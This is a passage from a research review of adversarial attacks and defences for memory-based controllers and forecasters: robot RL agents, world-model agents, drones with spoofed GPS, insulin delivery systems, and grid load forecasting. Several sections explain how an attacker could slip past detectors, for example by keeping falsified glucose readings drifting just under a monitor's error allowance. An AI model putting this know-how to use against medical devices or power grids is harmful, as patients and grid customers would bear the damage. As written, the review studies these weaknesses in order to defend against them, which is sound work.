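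Another of their theorems limits the damage. An attack can lower the total reward by at most α·D, where D is the largest change that a permitted false observation can make to the policy's action probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1, and

α = 2·(1 + γ/(1 − γ)²)·R_max

R_max is the largest reward, positive or negative, in a single step. With γ = 0.99, α is about 19,800 times R_max. The total reward cannot vary by more than 200 times R_max, so the theorem is informative only if D is below about 1%. That is too strict to certify most robots, but the theorem led to a useful penalty. During training, the method searches for the false observation that most changes the agent's action probabilities, and penalises the agent for that change. The penalty makes the policy smoother, so similar observations lead to similar actions.

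### Learning to attack, and remembering the past

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) analysed the problem by holding either the agent or the adversary fixed.

If the victim's policy stays fixed, the victim is simply part of the attacker's environment. The attacker sees the true state, chooses ŝ as its action, and receives the victim's reward with the sign reversed. The next state follows the probabilities

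p̂(s′|s, ŝ) = Σₐ π(a|ŝ) · p(s′|s, a)

The attacker's task is an ordinary Markov decision process, so finding the best attack is itself a reinforcement learning problem. The same is true for a recurrent victim if its hidden state is treated as part of the environment's state. An attacker that cannot see the hidden state has to infer it from past steps, and Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker an LSTM when the victim had one.

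If the attacker's rule stays fixed instead, the agent faces a partially observed problem. It never sees the true state, only observations that depend on it, so the best policy generally has to use the whole history of observations and actions.

They illustrated both results with a gridworld, a small board with a target worth +1 and traps worth −1. The attacker could report a neighbouring cell as the agent's position. The agent, which used a lookup table instead of a neural network, reached the target easily without an attack but repeatedly ran into a trap under the best attack. Its weakness therefore came from the policy itself rather than the fragility of neural networks. A solver for partially observed problems then found a controller with eight memory states that earned nearly the full reward against the same attacker.

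To see how memory helps, suppose the agent knows it was in column 2 and has tried to move right. Moves sometimes fail, so it is now in column 2 or 3. If the attacker reports column 4, the agent can conclude that it is in column 3, because column 4 does not border column 2. A better attacker would report column 2 or 3, since either report fits both possibilities. An agent without memory can't make this inference and has to treat every neighbour of the reported cell as possible.

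To do this, the agent has to compare each reading with what its own action should have produced. A memory that merely averages past readings would accumulate a constant false push, as the one-number memory does in the worked example. An agent that trains only with sensors that have not been tampered with has little reason to learn to make the comparison.

### Alternating training

For larger problems, where exact solvers are too slow, Zhang and colleagues trained the agent and the attacker together. They called the method ATLA, for alternating training with learned adversaries. It works as follows:

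1. The agent runs in the simulator while the current attacker alters its observations.
2. A learning algorithm updates the agent's policy to increase its reward, leaving the attacker unchanged.
3. The updated agent runs again, and the simulator records the true states, the perturbations and the agent's rewards with the sign reversed.
4. The algorithm updates the attacker to reduce the agent's reward, leaving the agent unchanged.
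5. The cycle repeats for millions of simulated steps.

Both sides use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that limits how far each update can change a policy. The attacker outputs a change for every observed value, and the method cuts off any part that exceeds the budget.

The agent learns from the false observations it received. Zhang and colleagues found that training it on the true states instead made the results worse. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026), a recent defence without memory, calculates its learning targets from the true states, but its agent chooses actions from the altered observations. Both approaches are feasible because simulators provide the true state during training.

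### Four simulated robots

Zhang and colleagues tested ATLA on four robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d, the four-legged Ant, and HalfCheetah, a two-dimensional running figure. Each earns reward mainly by moving forwards. Each observation has 11 numbers for Hopper, 17 for Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and 111 for Ant. The table gives the average reward without an attack and then the lowest average under any of six kinds of attack.

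| Training | Hopper (ε = 0.075) | Walker2d (ε = 0.05) | Ant (ε = 0.15) | HalfCheetah (ε = 0.15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no memory | 3167 → 636 | 4472 → 1086 | 5687 → −872 | 7117 → −660 |
| Ordinary, LSTM | 3060 → 784 | 2785 → 1259 | 5696 → −513 | 5609 → −886 |
| Penalty only, no memory | 3705 → 1076 | 4487 → 2908 | 4292 → 2511 | 3632 → 3028 |
| ATLA, no memory | 2559 → 976 | 3138 → 2213 | 4894 → 33 | 5417 → 2170 |
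| ATLA, LSTM | 3487 → 1224 | 3920 → 3219 | 5612 → 716 | 5766 → 2485 |
| ATLA, LSTM and penalty | 3291 → 1772 | 3842 → 3239 | 5359 → 3765 | 6157 → 4806 |

A negative reward on Ant or HalfCheetah usually means that the robot moved backwards. Earlier attacks mostly made these robots stop, but the learned attacker made them move backwards. Random noise within the same perturbation budget had little effect, and the ordinary LSTM policy for HalfCheetah still received a reward of 5395.

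The learned attacker reduced the ordinary HalfCheetah agent's reward to well below zero, both with and without an LSTM. Testing with only the strongest earlier attack would have made memory look like a defence, because under that attack the agent earned 2899 with an LSTM and only 489 without one.

### Memory, training and the penalty

Subtracting rows of the table shows how much each part of the defence added to the reward under attack.

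| Change | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory added to ordinary training | +148 | +173 | +359 | −226 |
| Memory added to ATLA | +248 | +1006 | +683 | +315 |
| ATLA in place of ordinary training, no memory | +340 | +1127 | +905 | +2830 |
| Penalty added to ordinary training, no memory | +440 | +1822 | +3383 | +3688 |
| Penalty added to ATLA with an LSTM | +548 | +20 | +3049 | +2321 |

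Memory alone does not protect a policy from attack, and in one study of insulin delivery an LSTM was less robust than the models it was compared with. Memory helps more when the policy is trained against an attacker, at least on Walker2d and Ant. On Ant and HalfCheetah, most of the protection comes from the penalty. But the penalty alone cut HalfCheetah's reward without an attack from 7117 to 3632, while combining it with memory and training against an attacker kept the reward at 6157.

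The table has no ATLA agent with the penalty but without memory, so it is unclear how much the LSTM contributes to the best results. Zhang and colleagues also calculated the penalty differently for the two designs. They bounded the outputs of feedforward networks, but used an approximate gradient search for LSTMs because the bounding method takes a lot of computation to apply to them.

The rewards also vary widely between episodes. Under attack on HalfCheetah, the ATLA agent without memory scored 2170 with a standard deviation of 2097, and the one with an LSTM scored 2485 with a standard deviation of 1488. Over 50 episodes each, the standard error of the difference is about 364, so the gain of 315 could easily be due to chance. On the other three robots, the gain from adding memory to ATLA is large compared with such noise.

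The standard deviations describe repeated runs of one trained agent, but agents trained the same way also differ by chance. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained 21 agents for each setting, ranked them by their reward under four of the simpler attacks, and reported the median agent. This prevents them from reporting only a lucky agent. About half of the agents were still less robust than the reported one, and the table does not show by how much, so a company would have to test the particular agent it planned to use.

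### What a learned attacker needs

The learned attacker must see the true state, alter every observation and measure how much harm each change causes, but it does not need the victim's parameters or gradients. It also needs many trial episodes with the victim. Zhang and colleagues trained 100 to 200 attackers with different settings against each agent and kept the most damaging. A robot that makes 20 decisions a second needs about 14 hours to make a million, and it would fall over many times during training. In practice, the attacker would need a simulator and a copy of the victim, as black-box attackers of trajectory predictors do.

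Once trained, the attacker is fast because it computes each perturbation with one pass through a small network. It uses only present and past observations. Unlike Joe and colleagues' attacker, it needs no forecast, because it has already learned by trial and error which changes help the attack later.

The theory guarantees that a best possible attack exists, but training doesn't necessarily find it. For 5 of the 28 agents in the full results, which include another defence, an older attack did more damage than the best learned one. Three of the five were the LSTM agents on Walker2d. The rewards under attack are therefore only upper limits on what these agents would receive under the best possible attack.

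### A retest in 2025

*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) retested ATLA against more kinds of learned attacker, using LSTM policies where the published code offered them. ATLA with the penalty had a worst score of 2408 on Ant and 3504 on HalfCheetah, compared with 3765 and 4806 in 2021. The HalfCheetah agent also scored lower without an attack, 5082 instead of 6157, so part of the difference probably comes from random variation between training runs. On Ant, the penalty without ATLA did better, at 3196, which reverses the earlier ranking.

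Their own method, VALT, uses a policy with no memory, which acts only on the current observation. They proved that the attacker's estimate of future reward is the agent's estimate with the sign reversed. The agent's estimate therefore shows which false observation would hurt most, so they don't need to train a separate attacker. One version of VALT had a worst score of 4647 on HalfCheetah after 1 million training steps, while ATLA used 10 million. Another version scored 2757 on Ant.

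These results weaken the case for memory as a defence, because a memoryless policy beat the alternately trained one on both robots. The learning algorithm also matters. Without any defence, soft actor-critic (SAC), which VALT builds on, had a worst score of 2979 on Hopper, well above ATLA's 1806, but −1953 on Ant.

An attacker that is too strong can also spoil the training. Nakanishi and colleagues found that VALT's policy on Ant became too pessimistic when every training observation was false, and that an equal mix of true and false observations generally worked well. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an overly aggressive attacker makes the task impossible to learn, while the policy learns little from a weak one.

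In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) addressed a similar problem, but their attacker disturbs the robot's movement instead of its observations. Their policy also has no memory. They weakened the attack when the robot was close to falling, and the robot learned to run better than it did when the attack was always at full strength.

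### When both sides remember

The theoretical argument for memory assumes that the attacker follows a fixed rule, but a real attacker can also have memory. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues, 2026) calculates the best strategies when both the agent and the attacker have complete memories. It uses exact strategies for small games, so its agents are not recurrent networks.

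In one two-decision game, the agent's expected reward was 0.25 when neither the agent nor the attacker had memory and 0 when both did. The agent's first move affected which situation came next, and an attacker who remembered that move could adapt the false report to it. Giving memory to the agent alone could not lower its best possible reward, because the agent could ignore what it remembered.

The result was the opposite in the Atari game Freeway, in which the player guides a chicken across a busy road. Over 12 decisions, the agent's expected reward was 0.857 without an attack, 0.759 under attack when neither the agent nor the attacker had a memory, and 0.817 when both did. Giving both a memory therefore recovered about 60% of the loss. Kaplowitz and colleagues had to start the game at random from one of two similar-looking positions, because from the usual start the agent could learn a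 sequence of moves that worked without using the screen images, so false images had no effect.

Exact solutions are feasible only for short games, since every two additional decisions multiply the solving time by 20 to 30, but MuJoCo episodes run for up to 1,000 steps. Kaplowitz and colleagues also proved that some games still have no policy that is best from every starting state, even if the agent remembers everything.

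### Agents that learn a model of the world

Many newer agents are designed with a recurrent memory. DreamerV3, for example, learns a world model, which is a network that predicts how the agent's surroundings will change. It chooses actions from a hidden state that it updates with every image. In *CIVA*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attacked DreamerV3 with full knowledge of its parameters but no access to future images. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 24 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255.

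The attacker first computes 600 perturbations on an ordinary run, each of which lowers the agent's estimate of its future reward. A matrix decomposition then extracts the 32 patterns that best summarise these perturbations. During the attack, the attacker only chooses how much of each pattern to add to the image, and averages these amounts over time so that the perturbation changes slowly.

The attack reduced a simulated walker's reward by 26%, while five older attacks reduced it by 2% to 23%. The new attack began a fifth of the way through the episode, so the walker lost about a third of the reward it would have earned from then on. In Pong, the attack lowered the score from 21 to 3.

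Wang and colleagues argue that the hidden state dilutes perturbations that change from image to image, but their tests support this only in part. Without the averaging over time, the attack on the walker was slightly stronger, reducing the reward by 26.8%. Restricting the attack to useful patterns mattered far more, since an unrestricted version of the same attack reduced the reward by only 12.6% and one with 32 random patterns by 6.9%. Wang and colleagues also did not attack any agent without a memory, which could have shown whether the hidden state caused the dilution.

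One of the older attacks adds the same perturbation to every image, as in the steering attacks of Deng and colleagues. It reduced the walker's reward by 23%, more than any of the older attacks that change with each image, but it reduced the reward in Pong by only 14%. A fixed perturbation can therefore work well against a recurrent policy, but not on every task. Each result comes from only five episodes.

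In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested four agents of this type, all with recurrent hidden states, on 20 simulated control tasks. The attacker again knew all the parameters. Attacks on the hidden state or on the agent's estimate of future reward could do as much damage as direct attacks on its choice of action. Perturbations early in an episode, or in many of its images, were especially harmful.

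The effect of early attacks is consistent with false information persisting in the hidden state. But a robot that falls over early also stays in a bad position, whatever its memory contains. A researcher could separate the two explanations by replacing the hidden state with a clean one when the attack stops, while leaving the robot where it is.

### Drones with false sensor readings

The attacks above require write access to the agent's observations. An attacker without this access can still mislead a drone by transmitting false satellite signals or disturbing its gyroscope with sound. In *ARMOR*, Dash, Chan and colleagues (2025) built a controller with memory to resist such attacks.

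Training had two stages. In the first, a "teacher" network received the sensor readings and details of each simulated attack, such as the affected sensor and the size of the error. It condensed this information into 20 numbers, and the policy learned to fly the drone using those numbers. In the second stage, a "student" LSTM learned to produce nearly the same numbers from the last 200 sensor readings alone. The drone flies with the student, whose memory covers only those 200 readings.

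In simulation, the drone using ARMOR never crashed and completed between 83% and 94% of its missions, depending on which of five sensors was under attack. A policy trained against an adversary completed 83% on average. The difference was much larger for attacks not seen in training. After training only on false GPS positions, ARMOR completed 60% of missions under a gyroscope attack, and the adversarially trained policy completed none.

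The experiment doesn't show how much of this comes from memory. A simpler policy without the LSTM failed every mission under GPS attack, but it also lacked the teacher's information about attacks. A mission counted as complete if the drone ended within 5 metres of its goal, so a GPS error of a few metres might not have caused a failure.

Slowly growing errors are harder to detect from a window of recent readings. *Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing* (2025) describes an attack that shifts the false position gradually to avoid the jumps that monitors look for. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) considers a constant error in the satellite signal. The attacker needs a signal just 1 to 3 decibels stronger than the real one, but no knowledge of the policy. Both attacks act on the satellite receiver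 and work the same way whether or not the policy has a memory.

Dash and colleagues also tested ARMOR against gradual GPS errors. It completed 81% of missions, compared with 63% for the adversarially trained policy, but its average position error rose to 3.2 metres, from 0.1 metres under ordinary GPS attacks. An error that grows slowly enough is nearly constant within any 200 readings, so the LSTM has little to recognise it by. Dash and colleagues used only preset attack patterns and did not train an attacker against the finished controller.

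## Insulin delivery: glucose predictors and safety monitors

People with type 1 diabetes produce no insulin and have to inject it. An automated insulin delivery system, or artificial pancreas, repeatedly measures glucose with a sensor under the skin, calculates a dose with a controller, and delivers it with a pump. Too little insulin lets glucose rise, which can kill within days, while too much makes it fall, which can kill within hours. The usual safe range for glucose is 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL).

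### A time step of five minutes

Most of these systems receive a new glucose reading every five minutes, which is long enough for an attacker to repeat Joe and colleagues' quarter-second steering calculation 1,200 times.

A glucose sensor supplies one number per step, far fewer than a camera image contains, so an attacker has to change that number by a noticeable amount or spread the change over many readings.

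The effects of an attack also persist in the patient's body. Injected insulin can take up to six hours to act fully and cannot be removed, so resetting a network's hidden state does not undo a wrong dose. Sensors under the skin lag behind blood glucose by five to ten minutes, according to *Empowering digital health management with on-device large language models for glucose prediction*, so the controller detects the effect of a dose late.

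Glucose readings often pass through several devices. In an example from *SAMD* (2026), a tool for finding ways to inject false data into medical devices, a meter sends readings to a phone, which passes them to a model in the cloud. An attacker who alters the readings at the meter or the phone can change the dose without tampering with the model.

### Safety monitors under noise and attack

A safety monitor watches the sensor readings and the controller's commands, and blocks a command that it expects to cause dangerously high or low glucose. Zhou, Kouzel and Alemzadeh (2022), in *Robustness Testing of Data and Knowledge Driven Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested how easily small input changes mislead such monitors when they are neural networks. (Xugui Zhou also led the study of openpilot's cruise control.)

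They compared a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a feedforward network without memory, with an LSTM that read six time steps, or 30 minutes, of data. The data came from two simulated systems, each of which supplied 8,800 runs. One combined OpenAPS, an open-source controller that patients use, with the patient simulator Glucosym. The other combined a simpler controller with the UVA-Padova simulator.

The Gaussian noise affected only the sensor readings and had a standard deviation of 0.1 to 1 times that of the data. FGSM changed both the readings and the commands, with a budget of 0.01 to 0.2, and the attacker knew the monitor's parameters. In one example, a tiny change switched the monitor's output from "unsafe" with 93% confidence to "safe" with more than 99.9% confidence.

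Zhou and colleagues measured the robustness error, the share of samples for which the disturbance changed the monitor's output. FGSM caused more errors than noise did, and the LSTM was more sensitive than the MLP to both. They attribute the difference between the two models to the LSTM's memory, because a disturbance affects both its current input and what it retains from earlier inputs.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate memory. If the MLP saw only one time step, FGSM could change six times as many numbers in the LSTM's input as in the MLP's, and that alone would increase the effect. An MLP that received the same six steps would have been a fairer comparison.

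The monitors' F1 scores, which combine the share of hazards caught with the share of alarms that were correct, show a less uniform pattern. Under noise on Glucosym, the LSTM's score fell by 36.8% and the MLP's by 9.1%. On the other simulator, the LSTM's score fell less, and the MLP's rose as noise increased. That MLP had missed many hazards without noise, and the noise set off many new alarms, some of them correct. Robustness error can also mislead, since a monitor that always output "safe" would have an error of zero.

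In a black-box test, the attacker queried the monitor, trained a substitute MLP on its outputs and computed the perturbations on the substitute. The LSTM monitor's error stayed below 0.23, about half its error under the white-box attack, and the MLP monitor's error was very small. The perturbations worked better against the LSTM even though they were computed on an MLP, which suggests that this LSTM was easy to disturb in general.

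An attacker would need write access to the monitor's inputs. Zhou and colleagues mention someone logging in to an insulin pump remotely and changing its commands. Because readings are five minutes apart, such an attacker has time to run an iterative method like PGD and no reason to use a single-step method like FGSM. PGD would have been a harder test for all the monitors.

### Medical rules in the training loss

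Zhou and colleagues also trained both networks with twelve medical rules. One rule, for instance, marks any command other than stopping insulin as unsafe when glucose is below 70 mg/dL. Another marks an increase in insulin as unsafe when glucose is below its target and falling while the amount of active insulin is rising. They drew up the rules with the same kind of hazard table that the cruise control study used to choose its moment of attack. The training loss becomes

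loss = ordinary loss + w·|y − I|

where y is the monitor's output, I is 1 if the recent state and the command match any of the rules and 0 otherwise, and w sets the weight of the rules. The network pays a penalty whenever it disagrees with them. The rules add no computation once training is over.

This reduced the robustness error by up to 22.2% on average under noise and up to 54.2% under FGSM. The rules probably help because most small input changes don't alter which rule applies, so a network that follows the rules is less likely to change its output. However, the F1 scores without any disturbance show that the rules could not replace the network.

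| Monitor | OpenAPS, Glucosym | Simpler controller, UVA-Padova |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| MLP | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| MLP trained with rules | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| LSTM | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| LSTM trained with rules | 0.86 | 0.90 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the rules improve robustness without sacrificing accuracy. That holds for the MLP, but the LSTM's F1 score fell by between 0.05 and 0.07. Still, the LSTM trained with rules kept the highest scores of all the monitors under FGSM. Memory therefore made the monitor more fragile after ordinary training but not after training with the rules. Similarly, memory helped simulated robots more when they had trained against an attacker.

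### False readings for a glucose predictor

In *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems*, Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2024) attacked a network that predicts glucose 30 or 60 minutes ahead. An app uses the prediction to calculate an insulin dose. They used a published bidirectional LSTM because the commercial model they wanted to study is confidential. They list a comparable product, the d-Nav System, which uses an MLP and an LSTM and has US regulatory approval to predict insulin doses.

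The attacker intercepts the Bluetooth link between sensor and phone and replaces the glucose readings. The attacker cannot change meals, insulin doses or other values, but can read them on the compromised phone and choose false readings that are consistent with them. The search ranks candidate readings by the model's loss, so the attacker needs a way to query the predictor or a good copy of it, although Elnawawy and colleagues call this a black-box attack.

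The attacker tries to make the predictor forecast high glucose when the patient's level is normal or low, so that the app recommends too much insulin. False readings had to lie between 125 and 499 mg/dL for a fasting patient and between 180 and 499 mg/dL after a meal. The lower limits are the thresholds for high glucose, and 499 is the highest value in the data.

Unlike the budget ε in other studies, these limits force the attacker to make a large change. If the true level is 90 mg/dL, the false reading is at least 35 mg/dL too high in a fasting patient and at least 90 mg/dL too high after a meal. The limits apply to each reading separately and don't restrict the jump from one to the next. An attacker who raised the false value by 10 mg/dL per reading, a fast but believable rise, would need 45 minutes to get from 90 to 180.

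The test used recordings from six patients in the OhioT1DM dataset. Without an attack, the root-mean-square error averaged about 18.3 mg/dL and never exceeded about 21. The attack increased the error for every model, and the increase was larger with the after-meal limits. The table shows how often the attack produced a forecast of high glucose for the patients it affected least and most.

| True state | Patient | Fasting | After a meal |
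|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Least affected | 67.4% | 44.2% |
| Normal | Most affected | 100% | 97.9% |
| Low | Least affected | 72.4% | 28.0% |
| Low | Most affected | 100% | 100% |

High attack success rates are weak evidence of a flaw specific to neural networks. To be useful after a meal, a predictor has to forecast high glucose when recent readings are high. If false readings look like a genuine rise, any accurate predictor will do the same. The experiment does show how much a patient depends on one wireless link carrying accurate readings. It tested only the forecast and did not calculate a dose or its effect on the patient.

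### A window read in both directions

A bidirectional LSTM combines the results of two LSTMs. One reads the window of past data from oldest to newest, and the other reads it from newest to oldest. Both use only past data, so the network can run live.

The backward LSTM starts with the newest reading, so that reading affects its hidden state at every earlier position in the window. By changing only the latest value, an online attacker can therefore alter how the network interprets readings that arrived before the attack began. In a forward LSTM, a change affects only the states from that point on.

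But like the trajectory predictors, the network processes the whole window from scratch for each forecast, so a false reading has no effect once it leaves the window. Until then, the attacker cannot change it, even if another value would work better for the next forecast, because the phone has already stored it. The search tool handles one input window at a time, so it may have chosen different false values for the same reading in overlapping windows. In that case, the success rates overstate what a live attacker could achieve.

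An attacker should be able to forecast upcoming inputs more easily in insulin delivery than in steering, because glucose changes slowly and the target model is itself a glucose forecaster. An attacker with a copy of the model can use it to plan an attack over the next half hour. Nobody seems to have tested such an attack.

### Screening the readings

A detector can check glucose readings before they reach the predictor. In a follow-up with twelve patients, *Learning from the Good Ones* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) found that a detector trained on all patients' data missed more false readings in patients whose glucose was often outside the normal range, because a false high value resembles their real readings.

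They therefore simulated the attack on every patient, scored the harm at each time step and grouped the patients by their scores. Training the detectors only on the three least vulnerable patients raised the share of false readings caught by 27.5% for one detector and 16.8% for another. A third detector already caught all the false readings, and still did with 75% less training data.

Every false reading in this attack is high, so a detector trained on people whose glucose is seldom high may learn to flag high values as false. A false alarm could then delay needed insulin for a patient whose glucose really is high. Precision, the share of alarms that were correct, fell by only 5% for the first detector and rose by 7.5% for the second, but it also depends on the share of tested readings that are false, and in daily life nearly all readings are genuine.

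The attacker in this study targets only the predictor and does not try to evade the detector. *ROAST* (2026), a later defence that also trains detectors selectively, extends the tests to heart data but still assumes the attacker is unaware of the detector.

### Predicting hazards and correcting the dose

A monitor that blocks a dose leaves open what the pump should do instead. Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues (2023), in *KnowSafe*, built a safety system that also calculates corrective doses. It sits between controller and pump and works as follows:

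1. Two LSTM-based predictors forecast the patient's state over the next 30 minutes and the next two hours.
2. If a forecast leaves the safe range, a planning algorithm borrowed from robotics searches for a path back to the target range that respects limits on how fast glucose can change.
3. Another recurrent network turns this path into a series of insulin doses.

The training loss uses medical knowledge at each stage. It penalises the predictors for impossible jumps in glucose and the dosing network for breaking rules about which correction suits which situation.

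Zhou and colleagues assume that the attacker has compromised the controller, for example with malware on the phone or through an unencrypted wireless link, and changes its inputs, outputs or internal values. They also assume that the safety system is tamper-proof and receives correct sensor data. They tested preset attacks, such as adding 32 or 64 mg/dL to the controller's glucose value or stopping the insulin, in 17,640 simulated runs of 12.5 hours. Without a safety system, 6,545 of these runs ended in a hazard.

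The attacks were then repeated with an attacker who knew the defence and its parameters and paused whenever continuing would have set off an alarm. The LSTM-RRT baseline has the same structure as KnowSafe but does not use medical knowledge. The model-based baseline uses equations for the patient's metabolism and predicts only one step ahead.

| Safety system | Failures, ordinary attacks | Failures, stealthy attacks | Glucose extremes, stealthy attacks (mg/dL) |
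|---|---|---|---|
| KnowSafe | 7.2% | 0% | within 70–180 |
| LSTM-RRT | 47.3% | 45.2% | 54 and 225 |
| Model-based | 78.9% | 76.8% | 44 and 255 |

The LSTM-based baseline failed on 2,958 (45.2%) of the stealthy attacks. It failed slightly more often when the attacker did not try to avoid detection, so stealth explains little of the failure rate. Its poor forecasts were a more basic problem. On the UVA-Padova simulator, the two-hour predictor trained without medical knowledge missed 21.3% of hazards, while the one trained with it missed 1.5%.

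KnowSafe's perfect score is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the stealthy attacker knows every parameter but uses this knowledge only to decide when to stop. An attacker who computed gradients through the predictors could search for changes that cause harm while keeping the forecast inside the safe range. KnowSafe takes about 50 milliseconds per cycle, so anyone with a copy could run thousands of trials between two glucose readings.

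In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues dropped the assumption of correct sensor data. They added a detector that predicts each reading and accumulates the errors:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + |x(t) − x̂(t)| − b)

Here x(t) is the reading, x̂(t) is the prediction and b is an allowance for normal error. The detector raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold. When this happened, KnowSafe used states reconstructed from older, trusted readings, and its success rate fell from 92.8% to 88.7%. The detector caught large false readings within a few cycles, and small constant ones did not change the doses enough to do harm.

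An attacker who keeps every error at or below b never raises S. The prediction x̂(t) is based on earlier readings, which may already be false, so the readings could gradually drift far from the true glucose level while each error stays within b. With b = 1 mg/dL, the reading could drift by 36 mg/dL in three hours if the prediction followed it completely.

### Limiting what a learned model may dose

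*KnowSafe* tries to make the networks more reliable. In *GlucOS*, Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues (2024) instead allowed for the network's errors by limiting how much insulin it could deliver. They wrote that no automated delivery system at the time used deep neural networks, because a single bad prediction could be lethal.

Their system runs two models side by side. A simple controller, the safe model, calculates a dose from the current glucose level and the insulin still active in the body. A neural network predicts meals and can dose in advance. The idea behind the limit is that all correct methods deliver about the same total over a long enough period and differ only in timing. In simplified form, the rule is

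Σ (d(i) − s(i)) ≤ 3·B

where d(i) is the dose delivered at step i, s(i) is the dose the safe model would have given, and B is the background insulin the patient needs per hour even without eating. The sum runs over the last three hours. A patient who needs 0.8 units an hour can therefore receive at most 2.4 units more than the safe model would have given. If glucose falls so far that the safe model stops dosing altogether, an attacker who keeps using the full allowance delivers no more on average than the normal background amount. The attacker could still deliver it all at once, which might cause low glucose for a while.

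The limit holds whatever the network contains, so it covers both a recurrent network with a corrupted hidden state and a malicious model that the patient has downloaded. Venugopalan and colleagues also describe how an attacker could mislead the network without touching the device. For example, a restaurant could serve an amount of carbohydrate calculated to produce genuine but misleading glucose readings.

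The researchers tested a network that output ten times the correct dose on 21 virtual patients. Without the limit, the patients' glucose was below 70 mg/dL all the time. With it, their glucose was in the safe range 78.2% of the time, compared with 88.4% under correct dosing. This exceeds the recommended 70% of time in range. The researchers also aimed to keep time below 70 mg/dL under 4%, but they don't report that figure for this test. They tested only crude attacks. A subtler attack might delay the extra insulin that the limit allows until the patient is about to exercise.

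Seven people with diabetes used all or part of GlucOS, though not under attack. Six used only its warnings of low glucose, and their time below 70 mg/dL fell from 2.7% to 1.6% over two months. One person has used the full system since November 2023. During one week with the neural network controlling his insulin, he spent 97.2% of his time in range and none below it. The safe model's commands replaced those of the network 27.1% of the time, so the limit often takes effect even without an attack.

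GlucOS does not protect against false sensor readings, which Venugopalan and colleagues exclude from their threat model. The safe model and the network use the same sensor, so a falsely high reading raises both of their doses and the limit. Another check stops insulin delivery when glucose falls much faster than expected, but false readings that stay high would hide such a fall.

Formal guarantees also depend on the sensor readings. In *Glycemic Safety Tube*, Singh and Basu (2026) derive conditions under which a controller without a patient model keeps glucose in a prescribed range. These conditions require meals and estimation errors to be bounded, but an attacker who controls the sensor can exceed any bound on the error.

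### False data in a real sensor

In *Toward Trustworthy Diabetes Technologies*, Bird, Mohan and colleagues (2026) showed that an attacker can falsify a commercial sensor's readings. They placed the sensor in a small chamber and pumped glucose solution past it, adjusting the concentration every minute to match a virtual patient's glucose. The readings went through a phone to OpenAPS, whose insulin doses then changed the virtual patient's glucose.

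A phone app written for the attack then overwrote the sensor's stored readings with higher values. OpenAPS increased the insulin dose, although the virtual patient did not need more. Whenever the attack briefly lapsed, the sensor reported the correct value again, so the readings jumped back and forth. Sensors normally shut down when readings jump implausibly, but this one kept working. Bird and colleagues reported the vulnerability to the manufacturer.

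During the attack, the average error of the readings rose from 3.6% to 18.8%. Bird and colleagues cite 20% as a clinical criterion for sensor accuracy, so a check of average error alone would still have passed the sensor. Sensor errors can also do serious harm without an attacker. The paper mentions a recent recall of sensors that read too low, with reports of 736 severe adverse events and seven deaths.

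The attack needed no gradients or knowledge of a neural network, because OpenAPS calculates doses with fixed equations. It supports the assumption of Elnawawy and colleagues that an attacker can replace glucose readings, although here the app changed the data on the sensor itself. Researchers could replace OpenAPS with a learned predictor or monitor in the same apparatus and compare crude false readings with optimised ones without risk to a patient.

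## Electricity and mobile-network forecasting: attacks on a stream of measurements

Operators of electricity grids and mobile networks have to commit resources before they know the demand. A forecasting model predicts demand for the next minutes or hours from recent measurements, and the operator switches on generators or reserves network capacity to match. An attacker who shifts the forecast can cause a shortage or make the operator pay for unused capacity, without tampering with a generator or base station.

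### From a load forecast to a power cut

Grid operators plan in two stages. The day before, an optimisation called unit commitment decides which generators will run in each hour:

minimise C(p) + S(u), subject to Σ p(g, t) = L̂(t) for every hour t

Here L̂(t) is the forecast load, p(g, t) is the output of generator g, and u records which generators are on. C is the running cost and S is the cost of starting and stopping generators. Other constraints limit how fast each generator can change its output. On the day, a second calculation divides the actual load among the generators that are on. If they cannot cover it, the operator disconnects customers (load shedding).

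Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, attacked this process by altering the temperature forecasts that load forecasters use as input. These usually come from an outside service and are easier to tamper with than the operator's own data. The attacker could change each temperature by up to 4°F (2.2°C) and did not know the forecaster's parameters. One version of the attack used a substitute model that the attacker trained on the same data. The other estimated the gradient by querying the forecaster with one input at a time raised and lowered, then comparing the forecasts. The table gives the average percentage error on hourly Swiss load.

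| Forecaster | No attack | Substitute model | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 1.68% | 12.72% | 13.09% |
| Simple recurrent | 1.58% | 9.82% | 11.68% |
| LSTM | 1.51% | 9.04% | 11.87% |

The recurrent forecasters did slightly better under attack, but every error rose to at least about six times its normal level. The feedforward network had 512 units in its first layer, while the recurrent networks had 64, so the difference in performance may be unrelated to memory.

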